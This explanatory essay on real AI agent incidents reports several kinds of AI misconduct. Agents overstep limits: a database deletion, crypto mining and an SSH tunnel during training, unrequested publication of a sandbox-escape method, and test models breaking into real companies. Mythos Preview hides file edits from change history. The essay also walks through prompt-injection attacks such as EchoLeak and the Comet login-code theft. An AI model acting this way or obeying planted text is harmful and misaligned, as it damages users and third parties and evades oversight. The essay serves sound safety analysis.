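*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collects reactions to the PocketOS deletion from security executives, many of whom sell products meant to prevent such incidents. Several saw a familiar failure. "The agent didn't go rogue. It guessed wrong with root access," said Ram Varadarajan of the security firm Acalvio. Root access means unrestricted control of a system. On this view, a rushed employee with the same token could have made the same guess, so it hardly matters that the user was an AI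 system, and the usual remedies apply: narrow credentials, separate test data and backups stored elsewhere.

The fixes support this argument. Replit separated its databases and Railway delayed its deletions. Either change would have prevented or reversed the damage, even if the model's judgement had been no better.

Darren Guccione of Keeper Security agreed that PocketOS had an access problem, but found it more striking that the agent "decided to do it". Nobody had asked for a deletion. His point is stronger if the agent is compared with ordinary software instead of a rushed employee. A conventional script would normally have stopped at the mismatched login and reported an error. It would not have searched unrelated files for a token or deleted a storage volume to fix a login. The token had been dangerous since PocketOS created it, but the database was lost during routine work because the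 agent improvised.

The access argument is more useful for preventing a repeat, while Guccione's reply explains why agents make old mistakes in access management more damaging. Neither argument depends on the agents having had purposes of their own. Each action can be explained as a poor attempt at assigned work, whether restoring a database that appeared empty, clearing a login error or answering a question.

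Operators can't predict every step an agent might improvise, but they can find out which data and credentials it can access. Heise online reports that Lemkin similarly warned users, a few days after losing his database, to be completely sure what data an agent can touch, because it will touch it.

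## Browsing agents steered by text that outsiders planted

The agents at Replit, PocketOS and Meta went wrong without anyone trying to mislead them. Strangers can mislead an agent that reads web pages, email or shared files, because they write much of what it reads. *Prompt injection* means planting text in that material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A person usually plants the text, but in UK government tests with open internet access, an agent planted instructions for other AI systems.

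### Instructions and content in one input

Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, apparently from a supplier, includes an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the customer list to an outside address. The scaffold fetches the message and adds it to the conversation below the owner's request. The model receives the request, the supplier's prices and the stranger's instruction as a single run of text. If the model responds with a tool call that forwards the list, the scaffold runs it, because the owner has allowed the agent to send email.

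ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who writes that these attacks work because models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. He explains that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the fragments of text that a model processes.

Older software handles this problem better. A well-written program can pass a customer's name to a database purely as data, and the database will never run it as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Scaffolds can label which text came from the user, and developers can train models to respect the labels, but that only makes a model less likely to obey instructions that outsiders planted.

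The shop's agent only needs enough initiative here to choose the steps of a task, but a stranger has set part of that task. The access comes through permissions that the owner granted for her own purposes.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents and adding relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot only had to retrieve the email while answering a question, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

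The planted text could make Copilot leak anything it had retrieved from the user's Microsoft 365 services. Copilot didn't need a tool for sending data to outsiders. Its answer included a reference to an image, and the user's browser sent the stolen text to the attacker when it automatically fetched the image.

Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* traces how it got past each defence. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email seemed harmless. A filter removed outside links but missed one way of writing them. Another rule limited which sites the page could contact but allowed a Microsoft domain that the attack could use. *EchoLeak* calls the result a complete failure of the system's isolation, which seems fair, since the data could get out without any single defence failing completely.

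Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to do anything. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a theft was possible in a major product, but not that it was common. Aim Labs described it as the first AI vulnerability of its kind to need no click, but Willison (2025) called it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

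### The Comet disclosure

Attackers had to find an unusual way to get data out of Copilot. A browsing agent can make this much easier because it can type and post on websites. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that does both for the user. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing a similar agent, examined Comet in July 2025.

Chaikin and Sahib found in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary, the Comet browser gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request. To demonstrate this, they hid instructions in a Reddit comment. The user opened the page and pressed the button for a summary. Without any further action from the user, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply to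 the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading another, so a malicious comment on Reddit can't open the reader's email. That protection didn't help here because the agent moved between sites using the user's logins. It could have reached a bank account or a company's internal systems in the same way. A model with no tools could at worst have written a misleading summary of the same page.

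Perplexity made a first fix within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then found in further testing that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed it. This may be partly because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, but they warn that a model's output is still unsafe after the model has read both. They therefore also propose safeguards outside the model. The browser should compare each proposed action with the user's request, and ask the user to confirm sensitive steps such as sending an email. It should also keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and give it as few permissions as possible.

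Asking the user to confirm actions is probably the weakest of these safeguards in practice. It would have stopped the Reddit reply only if the user had read the confirmation prompt, and experienced users of agents such as Claude Code often approve everything automatically.

*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later page by one of the Brave researchers, reports that further disclosures showed the whole industry to be at risk, not just Comet. It adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

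### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In the Comet demonstration, the agent had access to the Gmail account, read the Reddit comment and could post a reply.

Removing any one of them would have blocked that theft:

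- **Private data:** If Comet had summarised the page in a separate window with no logins, the agent might still have obeyed the comment, but it would have found a sign-in page where the code should have been.
- **Untrusted content:** If Comet had left readers' comments out of the model's input, the agent would have had the user's logins but never received the instruction.
- **Outward channel:** If the agent had been unable to post or to contact any address the attacker could watch, it could have read the code but not passed it on.

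The outward channel is the hardest to rule out. EchoLeak sent data out through the display of an image, which few people would think of as a way to send a message. An agent that can load any web address can put data in the address itself, so blocking email and posting does not close the channel.

Removing any of the conditions also makes the agent less useful. Willison calls access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place", and an email assistant that can't read messages from strangers or send replies has little use. Removing a condition is easier one task at a time. An agent summarising a Reddit page, for example, doesn't need access to anyone's inbox.

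The three conditions apply only to theft. An outsider could also plant text instructing an agent to delete files, which requires no outward channel. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database on its own mistaken initiative, but an agent with the same token could have done so on an outsider's instructions.

### How often the attacks succeed

Newer models are much harder to redirect. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates for attacks on agents that operate a computer. A single attempt worked 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. In browser tests without added safeguards, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 1 of 148 cases.

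Claude Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, did better still. Attacks on browsing agents running it failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The security firm Gray Swan runs a more general test that gives attackers 15 attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on that test, and Opus 5 soon beat it.

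| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART benchmark | 1 | 0.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART benchmark | 100 | 4.8% |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model | ART benchmark | 100 | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
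| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Rates from different tests are not comparable, and the Gemini figure predates Google's current models. But the improvement within each test is large, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, reports that resistance to planted instructions improved again.

The true attack success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

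### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can usually try more than once. At Mythos Preview's single-attempt rate of 0.6%, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, by the formula behind RepliBench's pass@10 scores.

The measured figure was only 4.8%, so the attempts were evidently far from independent. The model probably resisted most of the attacks almost every time, while a few scenarios accounted for most of the successes. Repeating an attack on a single target therefore helps the attacker much less than the formula implies.

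A low success rate is less reassuring when many people use the same model. If success depends largely on the wording, a text that works on one user's agent will probably work on others. An attacker could try different wordings against their own copy of the product, where failures have few consequences, and publish only one that works. The low rate would then mainly indicate how long the search takes, and would be a poor guide to how many users the finished text would affect.

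Even an attacker who skipped the search could benefit from scale. If 50,000 agents read a page with planted text, and the 0.6% rate from the test held, the text would redirect 300 of them on average. If success depends on the wording, most attacks would redirect fewer agents, and an occasional one would redirect nearly all of them. The redirected agents could do serious harm if they had access to their users' email, but without logins they might just produce some strange summaries.

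### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An attacker who already controls a user's computer may not need planted text. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, described an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention AI. In a fuller report published on 3 November, Binance said the attackers had also used one of its internal AI tools.

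*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report. In June the attackers infected one engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the compromised computer and the AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

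Commentators disagree about how much AI is to blame for this. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees' use of AI to write software and describes the internal tool as hijacked. The case for blaming AI coding is weak. The engineer whose computer was infected in June wanted to install an AI coding tool, but a malicious advertisement led him to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. An advertisement for something unrelated to AI could have done the same.

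Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other methods, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". He was struck that the victim's AI had helped the attacker. According to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, included "AI techniques" in his list of the attackers' methods, but the phrase is too vague to establish much.

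Segal's reading fits the reported sequence better. The tool helped the attackers reach two more computers, but the theft relied on stolen credentials. The tool's importance depends on whether they could have reached those computers without it, which the sequence of events alone doesn't show.

It is also doubtful that this was prompt injection. Constantin mentions no planted text, and intruders on an engineer's computer could have given the tool instructions as if they were the engineer. In that case, separating trusted instructions from untrusted content would not have helped, because the instructions would have come from a trusted account. Tighter limits on what the tool could do for any one engineer might have helped. Binance responded more broadly by rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and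 internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

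## Crypto mining in a training run and a requested sandbox escape

People used an AI tool to carry out the Binance theft, but a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba concluded that what looked like an intruder's activity came from an agent it was training. The story reached a wide audience in March 2026, when Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the agent, ROME, "went rogue and started a side hustle". A month later, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. Retellings have added a motive to the ROME story and omitted that the Claude model had been asked to escape.

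### What the ROME team saw

The original account of ROME is a few paragraphs in *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report by Wang, Xu and colleagues. The team was training agents to write software and use a computer's command line. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and a separate program controlled which outside systems the sandbox could contact.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses heavy computation to earn digital currency. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, either an intruder or a mistake in the rules for outbound traffic. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

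Wang and colleagues then compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs recorded it starting the steps that led to the traffic. None of this was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This kind of encrypted connection starts inside a network and gives an outside computer a way back in. A firewall that blocks incoming connections may not stop it, because the tunnel starts as an outgoing connection. The team also saw the agent mine cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training.

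The team responded by changing the agent's training data. It sorted the unsafe behaviour in the logs into broad categories and built tasks that contained traps, such as a coding task that the agent could finish quickly by altering protected system files. The team then produced example runs that avoided the traps, for use in later training. It published no figures showing how often the agent had misbehaved or whether the new training helped.

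Axios also reports that the team tightened the restrictions on the model. Wang and colleagues don't describe this change, though they probably did change the network rules. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and ROME was stopped. This makes the response sound quicker than it was, because the violations had recurred over several runs before the team found the source.

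### Whether a person did it

Some readers of the technical report suspect that an intruder or an employee did the mining. Intruders often mine on hijacked servers, and a training cluster full of graphics processors is an attractive target. A tunnel also needs a computer at the other end to accept it, and mining proceeds have to go to somebody's account, but Wang and colleagues don't identify the owner of either. This is a real gap, although some public services accept tunnels from anyone, so the agent would not necessarily have needed an accomplice.

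The match in timing is weak evidence on its own, because the team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Even if only 1,000 were active and each agent ran a command every 20 seconds on average, there would be about 50 commands a second, so an alert caused by an intruder would also coincide with some agent running code. The match is persuasive only if the team traced the traffic to a particular sandbox and found the responsible command there. The team's reference to "specific episodes" suggests that it did, but it didn't publish the commands or enough detail for outsiders to check.

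The logs could also be accurate even if the agent never chose to mine anything. The team built its programming tasks partly from more than 20,000 public software repositories. If one of them contained a hidden mining program, an agent that ran the code would have started the mining, and its log would show the step that triggered it. Attackers do plant such programs. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity response centre, about malicious add-ons for AI systems that trick users into running mining software.

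However, the team first considered an intruder and abandoned that explanation after examining the logs. It also seems unlikely that the team invented the story for publicity, since it did little to promote it. The account sat in a section about training data for roughly two months before the press picked it up. The agent probably ran the commands, but it is much less certain that it wrote them in order to mine cryptocurrency.

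The full transcripts would settle most of this. Hidden code would be a poor explanation if the model had written the mining command and supplied the account for the proceeds, but the obvious one if the account first appeared in a downloaded file. Login records could show whether a person was using the machines at the time. The team could also try *resampling*, which means restarting a model from a point in a transcript, often with edited evidence, to see whether its behaviour changes. If the model kept mining after the team had removed every suspicious file and cut off all other users, the mining would be hard to attribute to anything but the model.

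Later coverage does not provide that evidence. The OECD's incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Reuters examined over 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models and found no evidence that any had independently escaped to the wider internet, according to AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Reuters evidently knew about ROME, because InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of its investigation, includes the case. Reuters may not have counted ROME's tunnel as an escape, since nothing suggests that the model itself left Alibaba's servers. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions.

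The agent may not have been ROME. Wang and colleagues introduce the incident while describing how they collected example runs from several models, including Anthropic's Claude and a much larger Alibaba model. But they also refer to records from reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was ROME or an earlier version of it. If one of the other models did the mining, ROME's own training can't have been the cause.

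### A side effect or a goal

Suppose that the agent did choose to mine. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. This phrase leaves it unclear whether the mining served a goal, because an instrumental action is a means to some end, while a side effect needn't be.

Training can strengthen a useless habit because it rewards whole runs. Under the team's final method, an agent earned a positive score only when its work passed every test. The method then divided the credit among the steps of the run, each of which typically ended in a tool call. The credit for a step was

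*G* = γ^Δ × *R*

where *R* is the final score, Δ is the number of steps between that step and the end, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ were 0.9, a step five places from the end would receive about 59% of the full score. The formula takes no account of whether the step helped. If an agent started a mining program and then passed its tests, training would make both the mining and the useful work slightly more likely.

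This could keep a habit going, but it would not favour mining over any other useless action, so it doesn't explain why the agent started mining. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME's training data may have included material on mining. Training can also encourage exploration more directly, as OpenAI later found when it examined rewards for agents that had probed their environment.

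Live Science also describes the mining as a way for ROME to achieve a high score, but the agent earned its reward by passing tests, and the cryptocurrency did not count toward its score.

An agent that wanted to acquire resources would mine because it expected the proceeds to be useful, so its behavior should change if their usefulness did. It should have less reason to mine if it already had plenty of money, and it might look for another source of income if somebody blocked the mining. It would also need to keep control of the proceeds and eventually spend them. A habit left over from training would be much less sensitive to these conditions. Semafor links ROME to "convergent instrumental goals", the same idea that OpenAI raised over o1, but seeking resources for a further purpose is only one possible reason to run a mining program.

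Wang and colleagues report none of these signs, but they also don't report looking for them. An agent with a programming task had little obvious use for cryptocurrency, so the mining is somewhat more likely to have been a side effect. The tunnel is slightly easier to explain as serving a goal, since an outside connection could have many uses. But system administrators use tunnels routinely, and the model could have reproduced a familiar set of commands without planning to use the connection. The published evidence isn't enough to determine whether either behavior was a side effect or served a goal.

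The case is therefore hard to classify. If the mining was a misguided attempt to complete the task, the agent used a method nobody had requested. If the agent wanted the currency for something else, it was pursuing an end unrelated to its task, which the agents at Replit and PocketOS showed no sign of doing. If the mining was a habit left over from training, neither description fits well. It is also unclear how the agent got access. Overly broad permissions could explain its use of the graphics processors, but the sandbox's network rules should have controlled the tunnel, so either somebody had set those rules wrongly or the agent got past them.

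### The escape that Mythos Preview was told to attempt

The sandbox escape is more clearly documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox computer. The simulated user told the model to try to escape and to notify the researcher running the test.

The model succeeded by combining several steps to gain broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. It then emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message, and posted details of its method on several hard-to-find public websites.

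| Action | Had the simulated user asked for it? |
|---|---|
| Escaping from the sandbox | Yes |
| Gaining broad internet access | Not by name, but it served the request |
| Notifying the researcher | Yes |
| Publishing details of the method | No |

Popular accounts often leave out that the escape was requested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Broke Containment and Emailed a Researcher During Testing* opens with the sandwich and the email, then describes how the model got around its restrictions without mentioning that it had been told to try. gentic.news calls the email autonomous and describes the escape as a kind of safety failure that researchers work to prevent. Both accounts present an assigned task as the model's own decision. The researcher's surprise probably contributed to this misreading, because an unexpected email sounds like an unrequested one. Futurism correctly identifies the public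 posts as the unrequested part.

Like the Zero Energy results, the escape is evidence of ability rather than inclination, because the simulated user had told the model to attempt it. The model decided only how to do it. The sandbox was supposed to contain the model, but leaving it was not unintended access in the usual sense, because the user had asked for it.

Unlike the escape, the posts were not requested. The model may have been trying to prove that its escape had worked, which would make the posts a means of completing the assignment. But it had already told the researcher, and publishing the method could have helped strangers repeat it. A security consultant hired to break into a client's building would be expected to tell the client how they did it, but not to post the instructions online. The posts are better evidence than the escape of a tendency to take unrequested actions, but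 they come from one run of an early version of the model.

The "escape" in this test did not give the model a way to keep operating without Anthropic. The sandbox was on a different computer from the one running the model, and the model did not show that it could access its own weights or reach Anthropic's internal systems.

Before releasing the first early version of Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review to guard against a model damaging the company's internal systems. The review was successful, but early versions later behaved badly in ways that seriously concerned Anthropic. The company describes the final Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model at that point, but warns that its rare bad actions are more worrying because it is more capable.

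A less famous incident in the same testing reveals more about what the model might do unprompted. According to Futurism, Mythos Preview found a way to edit files without permission, then took steps to keep its changes out of the change history. The PocketOS agent arguably also broke a boundary by a means nobody had requested when it used its borrowed token, but it did not hide what it had done.

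## Claude models that reached real companies from tests described as offline

Mythos Preview left its sandbox because a simulated user had told it to. Other Claude models attacked real organisations during tests, though nobody had asked them to leave the exercise and the prompt said there was no internet access. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and a fourth in September. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test set-up, but by September it also blamed the models.

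Irregular, an outside testing company, built all the capture-the-flag tasks. Each prompt described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but none specified which systems were in scope. A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic had noticed. Anthropic had switched off the cyber classifiers, as testers usually do, but the models kept their ordinary safety training. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn.

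The models needed little skill to reach the internet. They needed more to get into the organisations they found there, though Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes their methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. The models therefore gained unintended access first through a boundary the operators had set up wrongly, and then by breaking through the defences of outside organisations.

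### What each model did

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. Within about 30 actions, it found login details inside the exercise that gave it a connection to the real internet. It also read that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, which did not exist on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks it is plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but is unsure.

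The model needed a PyPI account to publish anything. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. It spent most of the run on this problem. It tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It published the package after about 1,400 actions.

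PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

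Mythos 5 had considered early on that this might be happening. It wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet" and that uploading to the real site would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. One reason was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them. (A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses it, so the correct date can look like the future.)

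In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else belonging to the company. It found the website of a real company with almost the same name. The model wrote that the website was real, then broke in, downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and deleted an account. In four separate runs, Claude mistook the same company for the target. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

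The third model was an internal research prototype about as capable as Mythos 5. It was attacking its assigned target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the public internet. It ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning about whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one, which belonged to an unrelated company. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

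The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026, but Anthropic found it last. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a conflict between two machines' network addresses. It realised that the task was impossible and issued the command for giving up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it explored, got into a third party's machine, and used a password it found there to gain administrator access. It collected further credentials and read one person's personal information before it ran out of tokens. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and is less worried about it, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

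### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were offline, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic called this "arguably" reasonable. It also found it encouraging that the research prototype, the newest of the three models it then knew about, had stopped without being told to.

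A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described an operational failure but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The full assessment in September calls these *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

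A model can misread the evidence or act despite the risk of hurting somebody, and it can have either fault without the other. Opus 4.7 read the main evidence correctly, since it wrote that the company was real, but it attacked without checking whether it was allowed to. A model that misread all the evidence but stopped whenever a mistake might hurt somebody would have done no harm. Mythos 5 seems to have had both faults, and Anthropic is most concerned about that case.

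The July explanation holds only if the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. A chain of thought can't establish this, because a model may write that a system is simulated without this much affecting what it does next. Anthropic therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the chain of thought accurately reflecting what the models believed.

### The same evidence without the context

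Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and ignored the question for the other 27%.

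This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It is less conclusive about bias, because the copies had not read the prompt. Someone told that there is no internet access should need stronger evidence of it than someone told nothing.

There is a limit to how much the prompt can excuse, though. Suppose that it justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each realistic output was four times as likely to come from the real internet. After *n* independent outputs, the odds in favour of a simulation would be

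1,000 / 4ⁿ

to 1, which falls below even at the fifth output. Mythos 5 received hundreds. They were not independent, since one extremely thorough imitation of the internet would explain them all, but that was a reason to test for an imitation. Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

The research prototype did test whether it was in a simulation, but still leaned towards believing that it was. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the prototype had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and most of the rest as ambiguous. Some evidence did point to a simulation, such as a missing well-known public storage site and some implausibly fast replies. When Anthropic replayed this stage of the run, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

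### Asking the models

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

When a run becomes too long, the scaffold compresses the earlier conversation. After the second compression, the share of answers acknowledging possible real effects jumped back to about 40%, even though the evidence about the outside world had changed much less than the form of the model's record. This jump is hard to reconcile with a steady belief.

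Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

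Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of Mythos 5's beliefs. That is right if the model had a settled belief. But it might have worked out a new answer each time, influenced by the wording and by what it had just done, in which case the answers would be unreliable but not dishonest. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

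Opus 4.7's answers were more consistent about whether the company was real, which they affirmed 89% of the time, and less consistent about whether the model was authorised to access the system, which they affirmed 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not. The second question is somewhat leading, so these answers are weak evidence that the model had recognised the problem earlier, but they do show that it could recognise the problem when asked. In replays of the key moments, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

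### Changing the evidence

Resampling relies less on the model's account of itself. Anthropic added technical details such as genuine certificate information to Mythos 5's transcript to make the internet look more real. Just before the model committed to its plan, these details raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them. In one replay, the model noted that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

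If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The result is strong evidence against the July explanation, but it does not prove that the model was pretending to hold the belief. A model that says a target *may* be real can still think a simulation is more likely. Mythos 5 may have sincerely thought so and been reckless enough to act unless it was nearly certain of doing harm.

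The next experiment fits that reading. When Anthropic added one line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route to upload the package, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 responded to permission rather than reality. The table gives the share of replays in which it acted against the real company.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
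|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record for a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, as one would expect if Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. The two notices about permission had a large effect, so the model seems to have taken authorisation into account but to have assumed that it was authorised.

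Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 would obey a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read. That fell to 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

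The finding complicates a remedy Anthropic suggested in July, when it thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. A rule at the start of a prompt might well stop an agent from going wrong early on, but these runs lasted more than a thousand actions, and a reminder became much less effective after three actions.

The research prototype's decision to stop, which had seemed so encouraging, turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance in every ten actions, the probability that it would stop at some point in the next 200 would be

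1 − 0.945²⁰

or about 68%. If the same reasoning carried it past each decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The prototype was much more likely to stop when it had a good way to do so. In one version, Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay of that version, it abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to use a command for ending its task, so a working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents.

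Resampling shows which changes to the text alter a model's behaviour, but not directly what the model believed. Each restarted model began with a transcript in which it had already gone wrong, which may be part of the reason it continued. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. Anthropic used models to grade most of the results, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the individual percentages.

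### Looking inside the models

Anthropic also examined the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Another measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

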